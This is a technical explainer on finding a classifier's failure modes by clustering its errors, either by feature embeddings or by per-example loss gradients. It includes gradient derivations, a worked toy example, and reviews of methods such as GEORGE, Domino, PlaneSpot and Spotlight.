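# Clustering Loss Gradients or Feature Embeddings to Find a Model's Failure Modes

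## Failure groups, feature vectors and loss gradients

Clustering a trained model's errors is a way to find out why it makes them. An analyst computes a vector for each example the model gets wrong, and an algorithm groups the examples with similar vectors. The vector can be the model's internal features, which describe the input, or the gradient of the loss, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to correct the mistake. Most published methods use features, but some use gradients.

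In a typical case from *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the language model BERT, trained to sort news stories into four classes, on 7,600 stories. The model classified about 93% of them correctly and made 475 errors. The error count doesn't show how many different problems the model has. The errors could be 475 unrelated mistakes or the result of three or four recurring confusions.

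Their method split the stories into 25 clusters. In nine of these, containing 452 stories in total, the model was almost always wrong. One cluster held 45 stories labeled "business", and the model had classified them all as "world". They were about a British supermarket chain, a Nigerian claim against Shell and a strike threat by cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model classifies any text with a country name as "world". Another cluster held 139 stories, nearly all labeled "science and technology" and nearly all classified as "business", on subjects such as Google's desktop search and Intel's quarterly profit. The errors in this cluster may be in the labels rather than the model's predictions. An engineer might address the first cluster by adding business stories that mention countries to the training data, and would check the labels in the second.

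### Errors, groups and slices

A failure mode is a shared reason why a model gets many examples wrong. The link between country names and "world" may be one. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a "fault", as software testers do, and point out that many mispredictions may come from one fault.

A failure group is a cluster of misclassified examples that some method returns. It may or may not match a failure mode. Researchers often assume, for convenience, that the two are the same. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure mode as a subset of failures, and Zhang and colleagues count each cluster of errors as a distinct fault. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), a team estimated the number of faults in LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, by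 clustering its errors. The network had made 1,215 errors on test images and 8,055 on training images. These formed 85 clusters, with 58 test images left over as noise. A simpler network, LeNet-1, made 1,542 test errors on the same digits, and its errors formed 137 clusters. The team tried several settings of the algorithms and kept those with the best scores, so other settings might well have given different numbers.

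A slice is a subset of the data on which someone measures accuracy separately, such as the x-rays from one hospital. It usually contains both right and wrong answers. Slice discovery is the search for low-accuracy slices that nobody has marked in advance. Wang and colleagues also require slices to be coherent, meaning that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also looks for sets of errors with a common meaning, such as melanomas on darker skin.

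### The two vectors

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The feature embedding of an input is the vector of activations at one layer, usually the last hidden one. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) report embeddings of 512 numbers for the image network VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50 in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. The network computes the embedding from the input alone, without using the correct answer.

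Many "feature-based" methods take the embedding from a different network than the one under investigation. Attaoui and colleagues did this in most of their tests, using networks pretrained on a large, general collection of photographs. Such features describe the picture but carry no information about how the failing model processed it.

The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the correct label. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss,

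L = −Σ_c y_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A story whose true class received a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. If the true class received 0.05, the loss is about 3.

The per-example loss gradient is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the model's parameters θ, at the values that training has reached:

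g_i = ∂L(x_i, y_i; θ) / ∂θ.

The loss gradient for example i has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, therefore read the gradient as a description of the parameter change that would make the model fit that example better. Unlike the feature embedding, the gradient depends on the label. It is also very long. For a test on photographs, Wang and colleagues used only the last layers of ResNet-18, a modest image network, and those layers have 8.9 million parameters.

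### One pipeline for both

The procedure is the same for feature vectors and loss gradients. The analyst collects the errors, computes a vector for each, reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and clusters them. A person then looks through the groups, or an engineer uses them to repair the model.

Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, ran this procedure on tissue slides and on ultrasound images, once with features and once with gradients, keeping every other step the same. They first shortened the vectors by random projection, which multiplies them by a random matrix and roughly keeps the distances between them. They then reduced the vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP and applied k-means, choosing the number of clusters between 3 and 10 by the silhouette score.

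A fair comparison of loss gradients and features must keep the rest of the pipeline the same, because the other parts affect the groups too. If a study compared gradients clustered with k-means to features clustered with DBSCAN, nobody could tell whether the input or the clustering algorithm had made the difference. Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 pipelines, none of which used loss gradients, and got the best results from pre-trained features with UMAP and DBSCAN.

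The analyst reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions because points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, which makes it hard for a clustering algorithm to find the boundaries between groups. UMAP links each vector to its near neighbours and then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close together. It does not preserve how densely the points lie, which Attaoui and colleagues name as its main limitation. This is a possible weakness in their best pipeline, because DBSCAN searches UMAP's output for dense regions.

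K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. It places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It therefore puts every error in a group, even an error unlike any other. The *Clustering* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends k-means for clusters of similar size, but there is no reason to expect failure modes to be equally common.

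DBSCAN takes a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours inside the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. DBSCAN marks the remaining points as outliers. Zeng and colleagues chose it for gradients because they expected mislabelled or corrupted examples to have isolated gradients, unlike examples from a real group. A single radius cannot suit both tight and loose clusters, so a later variant, HDBSCAN, removes the need to choose one.

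The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For a point whose mean distance is a to the other members of its own cluster and b to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). An average near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated, and an average near 0 means the points lie on the border between two clusters. Because the score measures only geometry, a clustering that sorts photographs by background colour can score highly and still be useless for diagnosis. The score also can't be used to choose between features and gradients, since it measures distances in a different space for each.

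Researchers developed the pipeline on small classifiers, but Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, applied a version of it to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations and derived 536 descriptions of failure modes. A language model wrote an explanation of each failure, and they clustered embeddings of these explanations instead of feature vectors or loss gradients from the agent's model. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its interface cannot see its activations or gradients, so text may be all they can cluster. Most direct comparisons of features with gradients date from 2021 to 2023 and concern small image or text classifiers, so it is unclear whether the same ranking holds for a large language model.

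### Two hypotheses about nearness

Henn and colleagues argue for feature vectors because they expect similar inputs to lie close together in feature space, and for loss gradients because they expect errors that need similar parameter changes to lie close together in gradient space. Either expectation can be wrong.

Suppose a model misclassifies two similar stories about a chip maker's profits. The first is labelled "business" but the model predicts "science and technology", and the second is labelled "science and technology" but the model predicts "business". Because the inputs are nearly the same, their feature embeddings will probably be close and a feature-based method will tend to group them, even though the two errors need opposite corrections. *ProbeLLM* addresses the same problem by requiring that the grouping reflect how the model fails as well as what the input is about. Huang and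 colleagues give an example from agents in which the same outcome, a missing report, can have two causes with unrelated remedies. The computation may have been too hard, or the agent may have stopped before saving the file.

The gradient hypothesis is also incomplete, because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small step from the present parameters. A real repair takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so two errors that start with similar gradients may still need different repairs. The direct test is to retrain the model on part of a group and check whether this corrects the remaining errors, as Henn and colleagues did.

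### Errors only, or all the data

Papers on this subject cluster different things, and results do not carry over freely from one setting to another.

Some methods cluster only the errors. Henn and colleagues and Attaoui and colleagues do this, and Konforti and colleagues cluster the misclassified part of a validation set. The person with 475 news stories that the model got wrong has the same task. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes most slice discovery algorithms as clustering a given set of error cases.

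Wang and colleagues instead cluster all the held-out examples, whether the model got them right or wrong, and then pick out the clusters with low accuracy. Their method has to separate errors from correct answers as well as one kind of error from another.

Zeng and colleagues cluster all the training examples of each class to find minority groups on which the model performs poorly, so that they can train a new model with better accuracy on the worst-off group. *GradientSpace* (2025) clusters a language model's training instructions, also by gradient, and then trains a separate specialist on each cluster. Neither method is designed to explain a list of errors.

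The choice of data affects the comparison because an example that the model classifies correctly and with confidence has a gradient close to zero. In a mixed data set, gradients therefore separate correct predictions from errors almost automatically, an advantage that feature embeddings lack. Most of this advantage disappears when the data set contains only errors. Success on a full training set is thus rather weak evidence that gradients will separate one kind of error from another.

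### What makes a group useful

Henn and colleagues consider a failure group good if an engineer can repair it by retraining on some of its members, which should fix the others without spoiling examples the model already got right. They argue that groups that make sense to a doctor need not reflect the distinct ways the model fails. On this view, the groups depend on the model and the repair method, and a person may not be able to name them.

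Attaoui and colleagues judge groups by whether they match a known cause. They altered test images in ways the model could not handle, such as blurring, so they knew why the model failed on each one. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that come from its most common cause, and a cause counts as covered if it accounts for the majority of some cluster. High purity can be misleading, because a method can raise it by returning many tiny clusters. A method that recovers artificial blur might also miss the subtler causes of natural errors, so Attaoui and colleagues also tested failures they had not injected.

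Others want groups that a person can understand. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car company that looks at a group of missed stop signs and concludes that its model fails in snow. Even if every picture in the group shows snow, the conclusion may be false, because the model may do just as well on all the other snowy pictures. Johnson and colleagues had people describe such groups, then checked the descriptions on new images. They found no significant link between how many pictures fitted a description and whether it was correct.

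A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 139 technology stories in the news example are easy to understand because their labels look wrong, but fine-tuning the model on them without correcting the labels would teach it the mistakes.

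## What a loss gradient records that a feature vector does not

The two chip-maker stories have similar feature vectors but very different loss gradients, because a gradient depends on the model's error as well as the input. A few lines of calculus show how the two combine in a classifier's last layer.

### Error times input

Logistic regression is the simplest case, and many two-class networks end in one. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds a bias b, and turns the sum z = w·x + b into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the label y is 1 rather than 0. Its cross-entropy loss is

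L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The probability changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = [−y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p)] · p(1 − p) = p − y.

Raising the weight w_j by a small amount raises z by x_j times that amount, and raising the bias raises z one for one. The gradient is therefore

g = (p − y) · (x, 1),

where (x, 1) is the input with a 1 appended for the bias. Suppose the label is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The error p − y is −0.8, and the gradient is −0.8 times the input, followed by −0.8 itself. If the label had been 0, the same input would have had a gradient of 0.2 times the input.

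A classifier with more classes works similarly. From the feature embedding h it computes one score per class, z = Wh + b, where W has one row of weights for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k). The loss is −z_y + log Σ_k e^(z_k), with z_y the score of the true class, and its derivative with respect to each score is again probability minus label:

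∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c = r_c.

The vector r is the residual. It is negative at the true class and positive or zero everywhere else, and its entries add up to zero. Because the weight W_cj multiplies the feature h_j, its derivative is r_c h_j. The whole gradient is a table with one row per class and one column per feature, in which every entry is a residual times a feature:

∇_W L = r hᵀ.

To compare two examples, multiply their tables entry by entry and add up. The sum splits into two factors:

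g · g′ = Σ_c Σ_j (r_c h_j)(r′_c h′_j) = (r · r′)(h · h′).

Two last-layer gradients are thus similar only if both their residuals and their features are similar. Dividing the gradients' dot product by their lengths gives cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′). *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to explain why gradients are good at finding examples of the same class. Two residuals with the same true class have matching signs in every entry, so their cosine can't be negative, whereas it can be if the true classes differ. If the layer has a bias, the feature factor in the dot product becomes h · h′ + 1.

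Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define the similarity of two inputs by how much a parameter change that moves the network's output for one would move its output for the other. By the same reasoning, a small training step of size η on one example changes the loss on another by about −η g · g′, where g and g′ are the loss gradients of the two examples. Training on the first example therefore helps the second if the dot product is positive and hurts it if the dot product is negative.

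### Four errors compared

A model with three classes and two features makes four errors. The last two columns give the cosine between each error's gradient and A's.

| Error | Features | True class | Probabilities | Residual | Cosine with A, no bias | Cosine with A, bias included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
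| C | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The table rounds the features. The last layer computes the probabilities from the features alone, so A, B and D would have the same probabilities if their features were exactly equal. In a real network with hundreds of features, small differences in many of them can add up to a different prediction.

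Clustering by features groups A, B and D together and leaves C out. But the gradients of A and D, the two chip-maker stories, point in almost opposite directions, because the model mistook class 1 for class 2 in one and class 2 for class 1 in the other. A training step of size 0.1 on A would raise the loss on D by about 0.14 and lower the loss on B by about 0.10.

A and B have the same true class but different predicted classes, and their gradients are still fairly close. The entry for class 1, their true class, contributes 0.81 of their residual dot product of 0.97. If the model makes two errors with complete confidence, the cosine between their residuals doesn't depend on the number of classes. It is 0.5 if the errors share only the true class or only the predicted class, 0 if they have no class in common, and −1 if the true class of each is the predicted class of the other.

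In C, the model makes the same mistake as in A, with the same confidence, but on an input that shares no features with A's. Without a bias, the cosine between the two gradients is zero, because changing the weights on the first feature has no effect on an example that lacks that feature. The bias applies to every input, so including it adds 1 to h · h′ and raises the cosine to 0.5. In a large network, this extra 1 usually matters much less, because h · h′ is a sum of hundreds of terms.

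Someone looking for every business story that the model classified as "world" would want A and C in the same group, but k-means on these gradients is more likely to group A with B, which is 0.99 away, than with C, which is 1.71 away. Wang and colleagues call the product of the two factors the "canonical" similarity because it follows from the mathematics of influence and has no weight for the user to tune. Their influence embeddings also correct for the curvature of the loss, so the product describes them only roughly. The product is the right formula for predicting the effect of a small training step, but errors with the same cause may not have a large product, as C shows.

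### Why correct answers shrink towards zero

The factor p − y makes the gradient close to zero when the model is confident and correct. If a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the gradient is one hundredth as long as the input vector. If the model is wrong, the gradient is at least half as long as the input vector.

Zeng and colleagues base their case for gradients on this difference. They illustrate it with a toy data set in which the majority group of one class forms three clumps, one of them close to a minority group that the model misclassifies. In feature space, a clustering algorithm can easily merge that clump with the minority. But the model classifies all three clumps correctly, so in gradient space they shrink towards the origin and form a single group, while the minority stays roughly where it was in feature space. The remaining points can then split into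 groups and outliers.

The argument works directly for Euclidean distance, but cosine similarity ignores length and so undoes the shrinking. Within one class of a logistic regression, p − y always has the same sign, so the plain cosine between two gradients equals the cosine between the two inputs with their appended 1s. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the mean gradient of the class before taking cosines. The near-zero gradients of confident correct answers then all become roughly the negative of the mean, so they point the same way. The mean lies near the majority in feature space, but in gradient space it lies between the groups because examples with large errors count for more.

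One of their tests isolates the effect rather well. On photographs of birds against land and water backgrounds, they compared clustering features from a pretrained ResNet-50 with clustering gradients from a logistic regression trained on those features. Within each class, each gradient was the feature vector with a 1 appended, multiplied by the size of the error. The gradient clusters matched the true groups much better, and this improvement must come from the scaling, since nothing else distinguished the two inputs.

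Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the shrinking erases any subgroups among the correctly classified examples. People looking for failures can usually accept that. They can still expect some correct answers among the errors, because an example that the model gets right with a probability of 0.55 has a factor of 0.45, almost as large as that of one it narrowly gets wrong.

### What is left when every example is an error

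Among errors, the lengths of the gradients hold little information. In a two-class model, an error means that the true class received a probability below one half, so the size of p − y lies between 0.5 and 1. The last-layer gradient of an error is therefore its feature vector, padded with a 1, multiplied by a sign and a factor in that range. The sign separates false alarms from misses, which the analyst can also do by sorting on the label. Within each group, the gradients have the same directions as the padded features, up to a shared sign, and the factor changes their relative lengths by at most a factor of two. If the analyst also scales every vector to length one, gradients and padded features give identical clusters within each group.

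The length of the residual is about as uninformative when there are more classes. If the model misclassifies an example and gives the true class probability a, some wrong class must have a probability of at least a. The squared length of the residual is then at least (1 − a)² + a², which is never below one half. It also can't exceed 2, so every error a softmax classifier makes has a residual length between about 0.71 and 1.41.

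The direction of the residual adds information to the feature vector by showing which class the model missed and which it chose. A four-class news classifier has only twelve possible confusions, so an analyst could get most of what the last-layer gradient offers by sorting the errors into twelve piles and clustering the features within each. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible confusions, and most piles would be empty or nearly empty. The gradient then has an advantage over sorting, because errors that share only a true or a predicted class still count as partly similar.

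### Earlier layers

The last layer holds only a small share of a network's parameters, and gradients from earlier layers are less easy to replace. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* contains the general rule, as part of a method for measuring how much each training example contributes to a model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) considers a dense layer, which multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix to produce outputs s. The gradient for that matrix is

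∇_W L = b aᵀ, with b = ∂L/∂s.

The vector b is the backpropagated signal, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs changed. At the last layer b is the residual and a is the feature embedding. To get the signal one layer earlier, the backward pass multiplies the residual by the last layer's weights and then by the slope of each hidden unit's activation function. With the common ReLU function, the slope is zero for a unit that was switched off, so that unit's weights get no gradient. The dot product of two examples' gradients over the whole network is then a sum over layers,

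g · g′ = Σ_l (b_l · b′_l)(a_l · a′_l).

Suppose a model misses hip fractures in two x-rays. It reacted to a mark left by the scanner in one and to an unusual bone shape in the other, but both images have the same features at the last hidden layer. If their labels are also the same, their last-layer gradients are identical. Their gradients in earlier layers can still differ, because different units were active in those layers. For networks with a single output and no shared weights, Charpiat and colleagues prove that if two inputs have the same output gradient over all parameters, then every activation that could have affected the output is the same for both, which equal last-layer features do not guarantee.

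An analyst could also cluster the activations of all layers without computing a gradient, but would then have to decide how much each layer should count. Charpiat and colleagues point out that a gradient already weights the activations by how much each one matters for the particular input. A fixed set of layer weights can't adapt to each input. However, a layer with large activations or signals can dominate the sum over layers.

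Charpiat and colleagues use the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss because of label noise. Once training has fitted everything it can, the remaining error on noisy data is mostly noise, and the loss gradients with respect to the output point in random directions. This is a serious problem when clustering errors from a badly labelled data set. Two mislabelled stories about the same company could land far apart if annotators had given them different wrong labels. An output gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the label, but for the same reason it can't show what kind of mistake the model made.

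Many networks use the same weights more than once, and the gradient for those weights is the sum of the contributions from each use. A convolutional network, for example, applies each small filter at every position in an image, so two images can have similar filter gradients even when the relevant pattern is in different corners. Errors caused by a watermark could therefore cluster together in gradient space even if the watermark's position varies between images.

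A transformer, the architecture of current language models, applies the same dense layers to every token of a text. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* works out the dot product for two such texts as a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each:

g · g′ = Σ_s Σ_t (b_s · b′_t)(a_s · a′_t).

For two texts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in that work's experiments with the small language model GPT-2, each layer contributes more than a million pairs of tokens. The sum over these pairs does not reduce to a product of averages. Suppose a layer has one output, and two texts each have two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The signals are +1 and −1 in one text, and −1 and +1 in the other. Both texts have an average activation of (0.5, 0.5) and an average signal of zero, but their gradients are opposites, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A language-model embedding that averages over tokens would not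 distinguish the two texts.

The algebra holds for current models as well as for the small classifiers used in most experiments. *AlphaToken* (2026) uses it to score single tokens during the further training of language models. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it at the output layer of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, to penalise wrong answers in reinforcement learning without also penalising the reasoning steps they share with right answers. Gradients for every token would have required too much computation, so *ResRL* uses the feature factor without the residual factor. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0% accuracy, against 52.1% for a method that reinforces negative examples without this correction. This is some evidence that the feature factor alone can be useful, but a verifier had already identified the wrong answers,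 which provided part of the information in the residual.

### Could features and labels replace the gradient?

The features, the probabilities and the label are enough to compute the last-layer gradient without backpropagation. The model computes the probabilities from the features, so the label is the only new information in the gradient. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the gradient for the last layer's weights has about 2 million entries, but 2,048 features and 1,000 residuals (the probabilities minus the one-hot label) determine all of them.

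Researchers have argued about this most directly in work on unusual inputs, such as a picture of a cat given to a model that reads digits. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed a score called GradNorm, which needs no label. It measures how far the model's prediction is from giving every class the same probability, takes the gradient of that measure, and adds up the absolute values of its entries. Familiar inputs tend to get higher scores. They tested GradNorm on a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with pictures from four other collections as the unusual inputs. They report an AUROC of 0.863 for GradNorm, compared with 0.827 for the best method based on outputs alone. AUROC is the probability that a familiar picture scores higher than an unusual one, so 0.5 is chance.

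They also showed that at the last layer the score is the summed size of the features multiplied by the distance of the probabilities from uniform. Used alone, the feature size reached 0.747 and the distance from uniform reached 0.817.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) used this decomposition to argue against the method in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* If the score is a product of two things that a forward pass already provides, the gradient is unnecessary. They compared seven gradient scores with two that used only the output probabilities, on six pairings of small image data sets. The best gradient score averaged 0.926, and the gradient-free ones averaged 0.933 and 0.935. These gaps are small compared with the variation between data sets, but the gradients clearly gave no advantage. On ImageNet the output probabilities weren't enough, but another gradient-free score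 reached 0.879, slightly above GradNorm's 0.864. It multiplied the size of the features by an "energy" score computed from the model's raw class scores.

Including gradients from the earlier layers did not help either. Huang, Geng and Li had found that using all parameters lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.811. Igoe and colleagues designed a score that should have benefited from the earlier layers if gradients detect missing features, but its AUROC fell from 0.925 with the last layer to 0.787 with all layers. They concede that gradients might contain useful information, but they think any that earlier methods used was easier to get elsewhere.

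Later work has only partly answered this objection. *GradOrth* (2023) uses the gradient's direction instead of its size, projecting it onto the directions typical of familiar inputs, so it avoids the formula that Igoe and colleagues analyzed. But *GradOrth* also works best with the last layer, where the objection still applies because the direction, too, follows from features and probabilities. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) answers the objection better. It keeps a separate gradient size for each layer instead of combining them into one number, and finds that unusual inputs have much larger gradients throughout the network. Adding up all the parameters, as Igoe and colleagues did, may hide this kind of difference.

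None of these experiments clustered errors. They tested the detection of unusual inputs, which requires a single score and has to work without a label. An analyst sorting errors has the labels and needs to know which errors resemble each other. The experiments also used image classifiers, so they don't show whether earlier layers help with a language model's failures. *GradientSpace* found that the similarity of two sentences' embeddings in Llama 2-7B poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients, so the two representations differ, but neither is necessarily better.

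Hanawa and colleagues ran a test closer to the clustering problem. They randomly merged the classes of a data set into two, so that one might contain cats and planes and the other frogs and cars, and trained models on the merged labels. They then checked whether each test example's most similar training example came from the same original class. Averaged over their data sets and models, it did in 75% of cases when they measured similarity by the cosine of full gradients, and in 64% when they used the cosine of last-layer features. The residual alone did about as well as chance, so they conclude that the whole gradient matters.

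The error information can't account for the whole gap between 64% and 75%. In a two-class model, the residuals of all examples with the same label point in the same direction. Among training examples with the right label, the last-layer gradient therefore ranks candidates exactly as the features do, apart from the bias. The improvement must come from ruling out candidates with the other label, or from the earlier layers. Activations from all layers, without any gradient, reached 74%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from including the earlier layers. Hanawa and colleagues rejected that measure because on some data sets it ranked examples much the same way for a trained network as for a random one. They used only test examples that the model had classified correctly, so the result may not carry over to errors.

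For the last layer, Igoe and colleagues are right about the information, but clustering algorithms work with distances, and the same information can produce different distances. The obvious alternative to the gradient is to join the features and the residual into one long vector. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum h · h′ + r · r′, whereas the dot product of two gradients is the product (h · h′)(r · r′). In the worked example, using the joined vectors makes the cosine between A and B 0.80 and raises the cosine between A and C from 0 to 0.59, because a sum can be large when only one of its terms is. Doubling the residuals changes the order, so that A is closer to C, at 0.85, than to B, at 0.71. The analyst therefore has to choose how heavily to weight the residuals, and that choice determines whether examples are grouped by input or by confusion.

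## Feature-based methods that add information about the error

Few published feature-based methods cluster features alone. Henn and colleagues and Attaoui and colleagues did, but even they used the labels first, to remove the examples that the model classified correctly. Most other methods add some record of the error to the features, so a fair test of loss gradients should compare them with features combined with error information.

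In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried starting their algorithm from k-means clusters of the embeddings alone, with no information about the error. The slices it found mixed different outcomes, such as false positives with true positives.

### One class at a time

The simplest remedy is to split the data by true class before clustering. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that does this. It is designed for models that do well on a class as a whole but badly on a hidden part of it, such as collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

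GEORGE takes the last hidden layer's activations for every example, whether or not the model classified it correctly, and uses UMAP to reduce each class's activations to one or two dimensions. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several bell-shaped clouds and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud. It tries 2 to 10 clouds and keeps the number with the best silhouette score. Sohoni and colleagues noticed that this missed small clusters even when they were well separated, and small clusters are often the rare subclasses with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore splits every cluster into five pieces and keeps a piece as a separate cluster if its points have a better silhouette score than before and it isn't tiny. Finally, it trains a new model to reduce the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

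Splitting by class adds the true class, which is one part of the residual. The two chip-maker stories have different labels, so they can't end up in the same cluster. But the split doesn't use the predicted class, so errors A and B in the worked example would stay together.

For some data sets, GEORGE replaces the UMAP output with a single number, which Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component. It measures how far the feature vector lies from the decision boundary, and on which side. In a two-class model with z = w·h + b, the number is w·h/‖w‖ up to a constant. It determines p, and together with the label it determines p − y, so it carries the same information as the error factor in the gradient and leaves out the rest of the feature vector. Sohoni and colleagues admit that using it amounts to picking out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. That can work when a rare subclass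 accounts for most of the errors, but it is little help to an analyst who is sorting only errors. Sohoni and colleagues also tried combining the loss component with the UMAP output, and the results got worse.

Sohoni and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features to work. The prediction depends only on the features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution in feature space, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, and a larger gap implies a larger difference. The argument covers only subclasses with different error rates, so two failure modes that the model gets wrong equally often could still overlap completely in the last layer's features.

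### Confidence as an extra coordinate

Another option is to append the loss to the embedding and cluster the longer vector. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this and found that it often missed the low-accuracy slices, probably because the other dimensions "drowned out" the loss. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the loss contributes less than 1% of the largest possible squared distance when added to 128 other coordinates, compared with a third when added to two.

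PlaneSpot, a method from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, keeps the number of other coordinates at two. It works on one class at a time and compresses the last hidden layer to a flat map with scvis, a tool that biologists use to tell cell types apart. It rescales the map coordinates s₁ and s₂ to run from 0 to 1 and adds the model's confidence H in the true class, multiplied by a weight w:

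R = (s₁, s₂, w·H).

PlaneSpot then clusters these triples with a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so that large clusters with high error rates come first.

The quantity 1 − H is the size of the residual's entry for the true class. In a two-class model, the class and H determine the whole residual. With more classes, PlaneSpot doesn't record which wrong class the model preferred. The user also has to choose w, and Plumb and colleagues point out that tuning such settings is hard when nobody knows the true failure modes.

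The map is also useful for visual inspection. Plumb and colleagues looked at maps of several large image collections and found that known low-accuracy slices were separate from the other images. Many of these slices formed small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss, even though the features contained the information needed to find them.

### Fitting labels and predictions too

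Domino doesn't use the failing model's features at all. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which places a picture close to a matching caption in one vector space. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then fits a mixture in which each slice S_j has its own typical embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ. The fit maximises

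Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

An example joins a slice if its embedding, label and prediction all fit. The exponent γ sets how much the label and the prediction count. If 90% of a slice's examples have the label "business" and 10% have "world", then with γ = 1 a business label fits the slice nine times as well as a world label. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10, which raises the ratio to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The ratio has to be large because the fit of the embedding is also a product, with a factor for each of its 128 dimensions. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

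Domino fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|, where p̂ and p are the slice's average prediction and average label. The difference p̂ − p is the slice's average residual, so Domino ranks slices by a quantity that also appears in the last-layer gradient. Opposite errors cancel in this average, so a slice whose errors were half false positives and half false negatives would have an average residual of zero even if the model got every example wrong. Domino makes such mixed slices unlikely by starting each slice from a single type of outcome, such as false positives.

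Of these methods, Domino gives the most complete information about which classes the model confused, since it includes both the true and the predicted class. But its embeddings come from an outside encoder, so they don't show how the failing model processed the input.

### Searching feature space for errors

The remaining methods search the features for a region or direction that predicts the error, rather than dividing up the data.

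d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, look for a ball in the last hidden layer's space where the average loss is high. The ball has a centre μ and a precision τ, and an example with features h_i gets the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖h_i − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm then chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss

Σ_i k_i L_i / Σ_i k_i, with Σ_i k_i ≥ S.

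Without the minimum size S, the ball could shrink onto the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. At 0.1% they generally found nothing in common among the examples, and at 10% the ball included too many low-loss examples. To find a second region, the algorithm multiplies each loss by 1 − k_i / max_j k_j to remove what the first region explained, then searches again.

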